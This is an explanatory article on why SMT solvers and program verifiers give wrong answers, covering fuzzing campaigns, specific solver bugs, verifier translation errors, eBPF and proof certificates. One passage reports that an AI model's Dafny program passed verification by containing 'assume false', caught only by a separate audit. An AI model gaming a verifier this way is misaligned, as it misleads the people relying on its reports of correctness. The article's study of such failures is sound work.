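STORM and YinYang each found 29 soundness bugs, but all of STORM's are wrong unsats, while YinYang's include wrong sats. The five soundness bugs printed as samples in YinYang's paper are all wrong sats. OpFuzz counts any disagreement between two solvers. Of the eight soundness bugs printed as samples in its paper, six are wrong unsats and two are wrong sats. The researchers chose these samples, so they don't show the proportions among all 184 of OpFuzz's soundness bugs.

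Most of the confirmed bugs that OpFuzz found were crashes or wrong models, which are easier to notice than a wrong unsat, rather than soundness bugs. For example, when OpFuzz gave CVC4 a formula requiring two numbers with a product of 1, CVC4 returned −3/2 and −1/2, whose product is 3/4.

Some bugs appear only when the user turns on particular options, and these matter less to most people. Of the 819 confirmed bugs that OpFuzz found, 489 (60%) were in the solvers' default modes, with 388 in Z3 and 101 in CVC4. Another 176 needed one option, and 154 needed two or more. The researchers counted a few options, including the one that turns on CVC4's support for strings, as part of the default mode because the seeds needed them.

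YinYang targeted default modes from the start. The OpFuzz paper, in a slightly later count that leaves out performance problems, lists 48 confirmed YinYang bugs, 44 of them in default modes. But the campaign tested Z3's string reasoning with Z3str3 switched on. Winterer and colleagues called this the default, whereas Mansur and colleagues say Z3str3 was not Z3's default string solver. Of the 37 Z3 bugs listed in the original YinYang paper, 18 involved strings. If Mansur and colleagues are right, up to half of YinYang's bugs in Z3 may have been in code that ran only when a user asked for it.

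The counts also depend on where the testers looked. The OpFuzz campaign tested each logic in proportion to its number of seeds. One logic for strings had 2,319 seeds and yielded 42 soundness bugs in Z3, while one for floating-point numbers had 40,320 seeds and yielded only one. OpFuzz swaps neither string operators nor floating-point operators, so the difference probably reflects Z3's code more than the tool. Equal effort on Z3 and CVC4 produced more than twice as many confirmed bugs in Z3, but Z3 is also larger, with about 436,000 lines of code to CVC4's 238,000.

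These figures don't give the probability that a solver will be wrong about the next formula. YinYang generated 800 million formulas and found 45 bugs, but the ratio isn't an error rate, because each bug may have affected one formula or a million. The researchers regularly ran both solvers on all the OpFuzz seeds and very rarely found one that triggered a bug. This is reassuring about familiar formulas, but the developers had been testing their solvers on many of the same seeds.

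By September 2022, the website of the Yin-Yang project, which combines YinYang, OpFuzz and two later methods, listed 386 soundness bugs in Z3 and 77 in CVC4 and cvc5. These counts are best read as a lower limit on how many bugs the solvers had. Newer fuzzers have continued the search, including *Once4All*, which uses formula generators written by a language model.

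## Why do SMT solvers give wrong answers, and are they improving?

Z3 and cvc5 are open source, so anyone can read a bug's repair and see which step was wrong. After the OpFuzz campaign, Winterer and colleagues matched 377 repairs in Z3 and 101 in CVC4 to bug reports. Most repairs changed only one file and fewer than 100 lines. The researchers read every repair of ten lines or fewer and found that most dealt with an unusual case that the original code had got wrong.

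### Wrong rules for simplifying a formula

The rules that a solver uses to simplify a formula, such as replacing "x + 0" with "x", must not change its meaning. If one does, the solver can give a wrong answer even when the rest of it works perfectly, because it is solving a different formula. Winterer and colleagues identify the rewriters, which apply these rules, as a weak point of both solvers.

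One faulty rule in Z3 concerned exclusive-nor, an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Exclusive-or gives the opposite results.

1. For two bits, exclusive-nor is the negation of exclusive-or. Z3 applied this rule to three or more bits as well.
2. With three bits, exclusive-nor should combine the first two and then combine the result with the third. If all three bits are 1, the first step gives 1, and so does the second.
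3. Z3 instead took the exclusive-or of all three bits, which is 1, and negated it, which gives 0.
4. The correct method negates twice, and the two negations cancel out. Z3 negated once, so its result was the opposite of the right one for any three bits.

The fuzzer's formula asked for three values for which the direct calculation equals the two-step one. Any values will do, but Z3 returned unsat.

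CVC4 had a similar problem with square roots. It replaced "the square root of x" with "some number y such that y × y = x", but no real number y satisfies this when x is negative. According to Winterer and colleagues, the SMT-LIB standard lets the square root of a negative number have any value, as with division by zero. The fuzzer's formula had solutions, all with negative x, but CVC4's replacement made it unsatisfiable, so CVC4 returned unsat.

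A third bug was in Z3's rule for `distinct`, which requires all the values in a list to differ. A loop in the rewriter stopped too early and skipped the last value. The fuzzer's formula required three truth values to be distinct, which is impossible because there are only two, but Z3 returned `sat`. Z3 used the faulty rule only if the input also contained `push`, a command that marks a point to which the solver can later return.

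The next table shows how small the repairs were for these and four other soundness bugs from the same campaign.

| Fault | Solver | Wrong answer | Lines or characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-nor of three or more values | Z3 | unsat | 17 lines |
| Square root of a negative number | CVC4 | unsat | 126 lines |
| Last value skipped by `distinct` | Z3 | sat | two characters |
| Variable wrongly reused during simplification | CVC4 | unsat | three lines |
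| No rule that a positive number's text never starts with 0 | Z3 | sat | two lines |
| Wrong range of positions when searching in a text | CVC4 | unsat | three characters |
| Chain of related sets mistaken for a loop | CVC4 | unsat | nine lines |

### Strings, nonlinear arithmetic and unusual combinations

Of the 157 soundness bugs that OpFuzz found in Z3, 56 involved strings and 53 involved nonlinear arithmetic, in which a formula multiplies or divides variables by each other. Together these are 69% of the total. Both subjects are difficult for any solver. For instance, no algorithm can decide every formula about multiplying whole numbers. A solver therefore narrows the search by adding *lemmas*, extra facts that should follow from the formula or the theory. A false lemma can rule out a real solution.

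A bug in CVC4's reasoning about the sizes of sets shows how a solver can give a wrong answer. CVC4 followed chains of related sets. If a chain returned to a set it had already passed, CVC4 treated the whole chain as a loop and added the lemma that all its sets were equal. But a chain can also lead into a loop from outside, like the rope of a lasso, and the sets before the loop need not equal those in it.

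The string bug in the table involved the empty string, which a search can find at the end of another string, at a position equal to that string's length. CVC4's lemma about possible positions was wrong, so CVC4 returned unsat for a formula that this case satisfies.

Some repairs in these areas took hundreds of lines. Fixing one soundness bug in Z3's string reasoning changed 572 lines, mostly in a rewriter. CVC4's developers deleted a set of faulty rules for formulas containing "for every" and "there exists" and wrote a replacement, which took 588 lines.

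Some faults appear only when a user combines features. Z3 lets users choose *tactics*, separate procedures for transforming or solving a formula, and 126 of the OpFuzz reports involved them. In releases 4.8.5 to 4.8.7, a tactic that removes "for every" and "there exists" from a formula returned unsat for a formula that a = 0 satisfies. *Once4All* describes a cvc5 bug that appeared only if the formula began with "there exists a number f", even though the rest of the formula never mentioned f. That phrase made cvc5 run different code, which rejected a correct solution. Philipp found that Z3, under two optional settings, returned unsat for integer division problems that have solutions.

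New features are another source of errors. Philipp got wrong answers from Z3's finite-set theory in every version he tried, from 5.1.0 to a build that included several soundness repairs to the same theory. Those repairs did not cover the union of a set with itself. He reported three Z3 defects on 18 November 2026, and the developers closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

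### The overflow check in cvc5's finite-field solver

One of the most consequential recent bugs was in another new feature, cvc5's reasoning about finite fields. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how the company found it while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. For example, someone could prove they are over 18 without showing their date of birth.

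A zero-knowledge program becomes a set of equations over a finite field, here the whole numbers below a 77-digit prime, with results wrapping around at the prime. The person making the proof supplies values for the variables, and the system accepts any values that satisfy the equations. If the programmer wants a variable w to be a single bit, the equations must include w × (w − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Without this equation, a dishonest user could supply a different number.

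NAVe checks a program by using cvc5 to search for values that satisfy the equations but break the property that should hold. If cvc5 returns unsat, the program passes.

Many of these programs split a number into bits, so their equations contain sums such as 2a + b, where a and b should be bits. Solving such sums together with the equations that restrict the variables to bits takes a very long time, and the time grows exponentially with the number of bits. A version of the finite-field solver that researchers described in 2024, the split solver, handles the two kinds of equation separately and passes information between them. One of its shortcuts was an overflow check:

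1. Two bits can represent at most 3, and in general n bits can represent at most 2ⁿ − 1.
2. If the solver has worked out that 2a + b = 4, and a and b are bits, the equation has no solution. The solver can return unsat.
3. The code made this check before confirming that a and b were bits. The test for bits came a few lines further down and controlled only a later step.
4. If nothing restricts a and b, the equation has solutions, such as a = 2 and b = 0. The solver still returned unsat.

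The solver also looks for sums of this form in ordinary equations, so a program could trigger the bug without splitting anything into bits. A single such equation made cvc5 return unsat for an entire formula.

Suppose a program should accept only numbers that fit in two bits, but its author forgot the equations that restrict the bits a and b to 0 and 1. The program would then accept 4, because a = 2 and b = 0 satisfy 2a + b = 4. A verifier that asked cvc5 whether the program could accept 4 would have received unsat and wrongly reported that it could not, so the cvc5 bug could hide the kind of mistake that these verifiers exist to find.

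*Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools for building zero-knowledge programs. Seven of them could make the tools accept false values, in several cases because a restriction on a value was missing. Two of the seven were in Noir, the language that NAVe checks. These bugs are separate from the one in cvc5, and TBTL reports no flawed program that passed because of the cvc5 bug. But the open-source version of Picus, another verifier, also uses the split solver, and blockchain systems that rely on zero-knowledge proofs hold hundreds of millions of dollars.

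TBTL's team reduced the failing formula to five lines and fixed the bug by moving six lines of code, so the solver now confirms that the variables are bits before checking for overflow. Alex Ozdemir, one of the split solver's original authors, reviewed the change, and cvc5 adopted it on 27 February 2026.

Few other solvers can reason directly about finite fields, so it is harder to find such bugs by comparing solvers' answers. But cvc5 had an older finite-field solver, and developers could have compared its answers with the newer one's on the same formulas.

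### Campaigns since 2021

Researchers kept developing new fuzzers after OpFuzz. HistFuzz reuses the structure of formulas that triggered earlier bugs, ET generates formulas systematically from a grammar, and LaST uses a retrained language model to write them. Fuzzing kept finding soundness bugs for at least two years. By September 2022 the Yin-Yang project's list had more than twice as many soundness bugs as the YinYang and OpFuzz campaigns had found by 2020, although the list may count bugs differently.

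Fuzzers that ask a language model for complete formulas are slow, and about half of those formulas are invalid. *Once4All* uses the model only to write programs that generate formulas:

1. GPT-4 reads the documentation of a theory, such as strings or finite fields, and writes a grammar for it.
2. GPT-4 then writes a Python program that produces random conditions according to the grammar.
3. The solvers try to read 20 sample conditions. If they reject any, GPT-4 receives the error messages and corrects the program, for up to ten rounds. For finite fields, this raised the share of valid conditions from under 30% to over 80%.
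4. The fuzzer takes an existing formula, removes some of its conditions and fills the gaps with new ones from these programs.
5. It compares the answers of Z3 and cvc5. If only one solver supports a feature, it compares different versions of that solver.

The campaign used about 3,700 existing formulas that had triggered bugs in the past and about ten million new ones. It led to 45 bug reports, of which the developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 by the time of the paper. Thirty-five of the reported bugs were crashes, six were wrong models and four were soundness bugs. Eleven of the 45 were in new or solver-specific theories that, according to the researchers, earlier fuzzers could not test.

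Another campaign had similar results. In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) had a language model mark the type of each expression in existing test files. Their fuzzer, Typos, then replaced expressions with others of the same type, without consulting the model again. They ran it for six months on 27 programs, including compilers and databases, and submitted 20 reports each for Z3 and cvc5, more than for any other program. The developers confirmed 37 of these 40 reports as new bugs and had fixed 26.

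Maltsis and Winterer do not say how many of the 37 were soundness bugs, but they describe one wrong sat result. The formula combined whole numbers with a cosine and, once simplified, required two whole numbers whose product is 6.95232. No such numbers exist, but Z3 returned sat with a wrong model.

### Better solvers, or fuzzers that have run out of new bugs?

OpFuzz found 184 soundness bugs in a year, and *Once4All* found four. One explanation is that the solvers have improved. Developers have fixed most of the bugs that fuzzers found, leaving fewer for later campaigns to find. The ages of the bugs also support this. Some of the bugs that YinYang found in 2019 had survived for almost three years, whereas most of the bugs in the *Once4All* campaign were only in development versions, which most users never install. One developer wrote that a report had found "a new bug that I introduced in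 my last patch".

These ages are minimums, however, because the researchers ran each failing formula on older releases and counted a release as affected only if the same formula failed there. A formula cannot reveal a fault in an old release that lacks a feature the formula uses, and a small change elsewhere in the solver can stop a formula from triggering a fault that is still there.

Three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old, and STORM, YinYang, OpFuzz and several later fuzzers had all tested Z3 in that time. The researchers do not say whether these three caused crashes or wrong answers, but their age shows that a fuzzer can keep missing a bug in code it has tested many times.

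The other explanation is that the older fuzzers have found most of the bugs their methods can find. The researchers ran their own tool and six others, including STORM, YinYang and OpFuzz, for 24 hours each on recent releases of Z3 and cvc5. None of the six found more than three bugs. The new tool found more, so the releases still contained bugs that the older methods missed. Code coverage stopped growing after about 20 hours, in most cases at less than half of the solver's code. None of the older fuzzers ran the code for cvc5's theory of sets.

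The *Once4All* campaign was also much smaller than some earlier ones. YinYang found about one soundness bug for every 28 million formulas, and Once4All found one for every 2.5 million. Once4All had an advantage because it started from formulas that had triggered bugs before, but four soundness bugs is still not a small number for the amount of testing. Researchers have also turned to other problems. For example, *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) looks for slow answers rather than wrong ones.

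The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the solvers. Fuzzers have tested the older theories heavily, and developers have fixed hundreds of bugs in them, so it would be surprising if they had not improved. The finite-field and finite-set bugs are in newer theories, where a fuzzer may only be able to compare versions of the same solver. A low count of soundness bugs in these theories may only mean that the fuzzer has no good way to recognise a wrong answer.

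### Wrong answers in the solver competition

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, gives each solver an error score for wrong results. In 2018, CVC4 and Z3 both had error scores of zero on 200 problems combining bit vectors with unspecified functions and on another 117 combining arrays with nonlinear arithmetic. A year later, researchers began finding large numbers of soundness bugs in both solvers. OpFuzz found none in these two categories, so these scores were not necessarily misleading, but they did not cover string problems, where Z3 had bugs.

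The 2025 results are just as clean. SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) gives cvc5, YicesQS and Bitwuzla an error score of zero on 1,040 bit-vector problems. SMT-COMP (2025) gives the same score to OpenSMT and Yices2 on 4,158 linear arithmetic problems, where the solvers also had to supply their models. This is good evidence that the leading solvers are reliable on problems like those in the competition, but these are familiar problems from the public SMT-LIB benchmarks. For 2026, SMT-COMP used fewer problems and drew them from the previous year's edition.

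Competitions can also miss a wrong unsat answer. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page from a contest for a related kind of solver, warns that the unsat answers it lists are not reliable. The organisers check these answers only by seeing whether another solver found a solution.

Some solvers now check their own answers. The version of SMTInterpol entered in the 2026 competition checks its proof or model before it reports an answer, except when the answer is sat and the formula contains "for every" or "there exists".

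## How can a program verifier pass an incorrect program?

A program verifier can pass an incorrect program even if its solver never makes a mistake, because the solver checks only the formula that the verifier sends it. The example below is a method in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It should return the absolute value of a whole number. Its `ensures` line is the specification, which requires a result of at least 0.

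```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  y := x;
}
```

The programmer has forgotten to change the sign of negative numbers, so for x = −1 the method returns −1. Dafny rejects it as follows:

1. Dafny translates the method into Boogie, a simpler language designed for verification. The result amounts to "take any x, set y to x, then check that y ≥ 0".
2. Boogie turns this into the verification condition "for every x, x ≥ 0".
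3. Boogie adds axioms that describe Dafny's built-in types, such as sequences, then negates the condition and sends everything to Z3.
4. Z3 finds x = −1 and returns sat, so Dafny reports an error.
5. When the programmer has corrected the method, Z3 returns unsat. Dafny's compiler then translates the program into a language such as C#, Java, Go or JavaScript.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) reports that researchers have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

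### Where an error can enter

If Dafny's translation in step 1 wrongly treated x as never negative, the condition would become "for every x ≥ 0, x ≥ 0", which is true. Dafny would then pass the faulty method even though Boogie and Z3 had worked correctly.

Verifiers built on Viper, another intermediate language, have had bugs of this kind. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces eight reported soundness bugs in three of them to faulty translation. VerCors translated the number types `int` and `short` into the same type. Nagini, which verifies Python, failed to track some changes to static fields, the data that all objects of a class share. Viper uses permissions to track which part of a program may read or change a piece of memory. When a program passed the same reference to a method twice, Prusti, which verifies Rust, created two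 independent permissions for it.

A contradiction among the axioms in step 3 is worse, because it can affect every program. Suppose that under one axiom, the first n elements of a sequence form a sequence of length n, and under another, no sequence has a negative length. Both look reasonable, but the first doesn't restrict n. For n = −1, they imply a sequence whose length is −1 and also at least 0. Z3 searches for values that satisfy both the axioms and the negated condition. None exist, so it can return unsat for the faulty `Abs` method and for any other program. But the contradiction may stay hidden for a long time, because the solver tries only some cases of each "for every" axiom, chosen partly by the terms already in the formula.

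Programmers can also introduce a contradiction themselves. Dafny accepts whatever follows `assume` without proof, and after `assume false` it can prove any statement. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a paper on training AI models to write verified programs, shows Dafny reporting success on a model's program that contained `assume false`, which a separate audit rejected. Dafny worked as designed, since programmers use `assume` to postpone a proof, but its success message did not show that the program was correct.

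The solver can also return a wrong unsat, as in the bugs described in the last section. Even if every earlier step is correct, the compiler can produce faulty code, a kind of bug that *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* calls "particularly insidious".

An incorrect program can also pass when no tool has a bug. The specification of `Abs` requires only that the result be at least 0, so a method that always returned 0 would pass. *MutDafny* (2025) looks for weak specifications by inserting an error into a program and checking whether Dafny still accepts it. In one example, a method collects the elements that two arrays share. Its specification requires every returned element to be in both arrays but doesn't require the method to return every shared element, so Dafny accepted the version with the error.

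### Fuzzing Dafny and Boogie

To fuzz a verifier, a tester needs programs that are known to meet or violate their specifications. Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, solved this problem for Dafny with a tool called XDsmith:

1. XDsmith generates a random program without loops, recursion or input, so the program can run in only one way.
2. It runs the program and records what each method received and returned.
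3. It writes a specification from these records and adds assertions, which are claims about the program's values at some point. It chooses whether these should be true or false in the recorded run.
4. It gives the program to Dafny's verifier. If the verifier accepts a false assertion, it has a soundness bug. If it rejects a correct program, it may have a precision bug.
5. It compiles each correct program that the verifier accepts with all four of Dafny's compilers and compares what the results print.

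In three months the researchers found 31 bugs. Dafny's developers confirmed all of them and had fixed eight by the time of the paper. Ten came from testing the verifier and 21 from testing the compilers. The ten include precision bugs, so fewer than ten were soundness bugs in the verifier.

The compilers look less reliable than the verifier, but they were also easier to test, because there were four to compare and any difference in output exposed a bug. Two later fuzzers that cover more of the language, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, found another 24 compiler bugs that XDsmith could not have found, nine of which were soundness issues. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration: A Case Study on Dafny* reports that researchers then worked with Dafny's developers at Amazon to run a fuzzer automatically as the compiler changes, and found three more bugs.

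XDsmith never generates loops, so the campaign provides little evidence about how reliably Dafny verifies them. To verify a loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every iteration, and much of the difficulty of verification is in finding invariants and reasoning about them.

Boogie has done well in a smaller test. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) describes a formal model of a small part of the Boogie language that can run programs, so the testers could compare Boogie's verdicts with what the programs do. Boogie was right in the vast majority of cases, and the failures the paper describes were completeness bugs.

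Fuzzers have also found bugs in other verification tools. Researchers tested the Frama-C analysis platform with Csmith, a program that generates random C code, and Frama-C's developers fixed fifty bugs as a result. Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated programs with undefined behaviour. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) reports several issues found by fuzzing VerCors, but it is mainly concerned with crashes.

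*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested a whole verification pipeline on 103 correct programs and 103 programs labelled incorrect. It obtained Dafny proofs of correctness for 72 of the correct programs and five of the others, so about one proof in 15 was for a program labelled incorrect. This is a rough figure for the pipeline, not an error rate for Dafny, because the benchmark's programs use Python operations that must first be modelled in Dafny. A Dafny proof can be valid for a model that behaves differently from the original program. A label can also be wrong if the altered program still meets its specification.

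Alastair Donaldson, who worked on several of these tools and wrote *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, is "not fully sold" on how dangerous verifier bugs are. Bugs that only unusual programs trigger may matter little to honest programmers, but compiler bugs are harder to dismiss because a programmer can't tell from the source code that the compiler will compile it incorrectly.

### Software model checkers

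A software model checker automatically explores a program's possible states and reports whether any of them leads to an error, usually with fewer annotations than Dafny needs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in Software Model Checkers* (2019), Chengyu Zhang, Ting Su and colleagues tested three model checkers for C programs: CPAchecker, CBMC and SeaHorn. They ran a program that always behaves the same way and recorded which branches it reached and how often. They then asked each model checker to verify a statement about these counts. A wrong verdict exposed a bug, with no need to compare against a second tool. They found 62 bugs across the three tools. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 58 and fixed 20. Some of the bugs made a tool reject a true statement rather than accept a false one.

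*Checkification* (2025) describes another method, from 2019, that compares several tools on programs generated from existing ones. This can reveal that one tool missed an error, but, like comparing solvers, it can't detect mistakes that all the tools share.

SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, awards two points for a correct proof and deducts 16 for a wrong alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancels 16 correct ones. Developers therefore have a strong reason to avoid wrong proofs on the competition's programs, whose expected verdicts are public. As with SMT-COMP, a record free of wrong proofs in the competition is weaker evidence about other programs.

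### The verifier inside the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or monitor the system. These programs use a format called eBPF and run with the kernel's privileges, so the kernel's eBPF verifier first checks that each one stays within the memory it may use and eventually stops. The verifier doesn't use a solver, and the programmer doesn't have to write a specification.

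The verifier follows each path through a program and keeps a range of possible values for every register, a small storage slot in the processor. It also records whether each bit in the register is 0, 1 or unknown. If a register can take a value outside its recorded range, the verifier may approve a program that reads or changes memory it should not access.

For *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (2024), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su ran programs that the eBPF verifier had accepted and recorded the values that appeared in the registers. They then added checks to each program that made the verifier compare these values with the ranges it had computed. If those ranges excluded a value that had occurred, the verifier had a bug. They found 15 bugs in a month, two of which would have let an ordinary user gain kernel privileges.

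The range calculations are small enough to verify mathematically. The tool Agni translates the kernel's C code for them into formulas and has an SMT solver check that the ranges always contain the actual values. Kernel developers now run Agni in their routine tests, according to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026). *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new method for multiplying partly known numbers, which replaced an older one in Linux 6.18. The older method also came with a soundness proof, so the new one was an improvement rather than a fix for a soundness bug.

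The stock verifier also rejects many safe programs, because it tracks each register separately. Suppose a program writes at most 800 − u bytes to an 800-byte buffer, starting at position u. The write can never go past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the position and the length are each between 0 and 800, so it treats a write reaching byte 1,600 as possible.

An add-on called BCF deals with this by letting a solver outside the kernel prove that the program is safe. A small checker inside the kernel then checks the proof. The user who supplies the proof may be an attacker, so safety depends on this checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while building a replacement that they proved correct in Lean. Six were unsound rules, four were missing checks, two were memory errors, and one let the checker accept certain steps without examining them.

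One of the unsound rules simplified comparisons such as "y × a < x × a". The rule is correct for ordinary numbers, where this comparison has the same answer as "y < x" if a is positive. But computer arithmetic wraps around. In 8 bits, with values from −128 to 127, 64 × 2 gives −128.

1. Take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The products are −128 and 0, so "y × a < x × a" is true.
2. The rule replaces it by a formula that is false here, because 64 is not less than 0.
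3. The checker now has a proof that a true statement equals a false one, which is a contradiction, so a proof using this rule can establish that any program is safe.

The rule omitted the condition that the numbers must have enough bits to hold the product. The researchers noticed this when they could not prove the rule correct. They confirmed that a kernel with the BCF checker accepted forged proofs and that a kernel with their replacement rejected them.

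Ordinary use would probably never have revealed the problem. On 1,588 program files from real projects, the kernel reached the same verdict with either checker. BCF failed to check 7.2% of the proof steps in one set of files, but those proofs were correct.

Soundness bugs in the verifier are a small part of eBPF's security record. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected vulnerabilities from kernel repairs, automated bug reports and public databases. Most were in the runtime, the kernel code that programs use while they run. Fewer were in the verifier or in the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code.

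Programs can also do harm that the verifier does not check for. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted. Developers have since fixed eight of them. The worst program copied about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory to the user for each filename it processed. The verifier's checks worked as designed. They confirmed that the copy fitted its destination, but they did not cover copying past the end of the filename, which the verifier could not locate.

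### Verified software that failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that keep several computers in agreement. The researchers read the code, tested the systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. The proofs therefore held for the part they covered, and most of the failures came from wrong assumptions about the rest.

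The dispute over libcrux in February 2026 was partly about where that boundary lay. CE Labs develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts. On 5 February, the company Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related CE Labs libraries. In one, a message counter could return to zero and reuse a value that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge encrypted messages.

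CE Labs accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith and, a week later, published a reply about the limits of formal verification. CE Labs wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". It attributed one fault to a substitute for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. Symbolic Software replied that CE Labs had ignored the most serious vulnerabilities and had later merged the fixes it first rejected.

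Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* listed three faults in the proofs and specifications for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers.

- **A wrong rounding constant.** To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. When ML-KEM compresses a number, it divides by 3,329, so 1,664 is right. When it decompresses one, it divides by a power of two, but the specification still added 1,664. At the strongest compression, decompressing 1 should give 1,665, and the specification gave 2,496.
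- **A missing conversion.** The specification for encryption added two polynomials written in different representations without first converting one of them, so the result had no useful meaning.
- **A false lemma.** A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. Its author had apparently copied the figure from a similar lemma.

The rounding error gives a wrong result for every input at four of the five compression levels that Symbolic Software lists. At the 11-bit level, the two formulas agree on about two thirds of the inputs, including 0, although Symbolic Software claims that the result is always wrong there too.

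The library's code was right in both places where the specification was wrong, so these two mistakes put no user's data at risk. Because the code did not match the specification there, nobody could have completed a proof that it did, and an attempt would probably have exposed both mistakes, which had been there since August 2024. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition.

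Nobody had made that attempt, because the build settings made F*, the verifier CE Labs uses, accept those modules without checking them. The module with the false lemma was also exempt from checking by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the check on. CE Labs' documentation nevertheless listed these modules as verified. CE Labs could still argue that no bug had appeared in code F* had actually verified, but Symbolic Software was right that readers of the documentation would have expected far more. F* was not at fault in any of the three cases.

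In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan fuzzed lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean with proofs of its correctness, and found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on, which went past the end of the space reserved for some data. The other was in the code that reads archive files, which had no specification. A specially made file could cause it to exhaust the computer's memory.

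Some readers objected to calling these bugs in a verified program, because Lean's kernel had accepted nothing false. Others replied that users run the whole program, including the runtime. The theorem does still hold, but for somebody opening a file from a stranger, the safety of the whole program matters more. The runtime is also part of Lean's own trusted base, as the reference-counter bug showed.

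### Proving that a translation was right

Verifiers change often, so a proof that the whole program is correct would soon be out of date. Gaurav Parthasarathy, Peter Müller and Alexander Summers chose to check each run instead. In *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator*, they extended Boogie so that a successful run also produces a proof, checked by Isabelle, that the translation was right for that program. The proof covers three steps:

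1. Boogie removes loops. It replaces each one by checks that the invariant holds at the start and that any single round preserves it.
2. Boogie replaces assignments by equations between new variables. For example, `x := x + 1` becomes x₁ = x₀ + 1.
3. Boogie builds the verification condition from the result.

For each step, the tool generates a proof that if the output is correct, the input is correct too. Together, these proofs show that if the verification condition holds, the Boogie program meets its specification. If Boogie had dropped an assertion from a faulty program, Isabelle would reject the proof. Users still have to trust Isabelle and the researchers' formal description of the Boogie language. They also have to trust the solver's unsat answer, unless the solver supplies a certificate.

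This proof begins with the Boogie program, so it would not reveal a mistake in the translation from Dafny. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy et al., 2024) addresses the same gap for Viper, which also uses Boogie. A single Viper statement can become many Boogie statements, most of which track permissions. For each program, the paper's tool produces an Isabelle proof that if the Viper program can fail, its Boogie translation can too. So if Boogie verifies the translation, the Viper program cannot fail. The method covers a core part of the Viper language.

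*Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers* covers the next level up, the tools that translate ordinary programming languages into an intermediate one. It sets out requirements for a translation and proves that any translation meeting them is sound, so one proof covers every program. Each of the bugs in Prusti, VerCors and Nagini described above violates one of these requirements.

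Nezamabadi and colleagues instead wrote a new verification condition generator and compiler for part of Dafny, and proved both correct in HOL4. The compiler produces code for CakeML, a language that already has a verified compiler to machine code. They compiled 18 example programs this way, including binary search, and ran them. The supported part of Dafny includes loops, arrays and recursive methods, but not yet objects. Dafny's own unverified front end still reads the source file.

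## Can a solver be made to prove its answer?

A solver may search through millions of possibilities, but checking its answer doesn't require repeating the search. A sat answer comes with a model to check. For an unsat answer, the solver has to supply a *proof certificate*, a record of the reasoning that rules out every assignment, and a separate, simpler program checks each step. A bug may still make the solver write an invalid certificate, but the checker should reject it. This approach has worked best for SAT solvers, which handle formulas whose variables can only be true or false.

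### A proof in two steps

A SAT solver receives a list of *clauses*. Each clause lists one or more conditions, at least one of which must hold. Philipp gives an example with two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so no assignment satisfies them all. A certificate shows this by adding clauses that follow from the earlier ones, until it reaches the *empty clause*, which has no conditions and so can never hold:

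5. Add "x". If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would fail.
6. Add the empty clause. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, far too many to try, but a certificate can still be short enough to check.

A solver learns new clauses as it searches, so it can write a certificate by printing each one. In the DRAT format, a certificate is a list of clauses to add and delete. Deleting a clause is safe because it only removes a restriction, so if the remaining clauses contradict each other, the original ones did too. DRAT also allows a solver to add a clause that does not follow from the others, provided this cannot remove every solution. For example, if swapping two variables leaves the formula unchanged, the solver may keep only the solutions in which the first is true whenever the second is.

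DRAT does not record which earlier clauses justify a new one, so the checker has to search for them. The LRAT format adds this information as hints. In the example, the hints are "1, 2" for step 5 and "5, 3, 4" for step 6. The checker follows the hints in order instead of searching, so it can be simple enough to prove correct.

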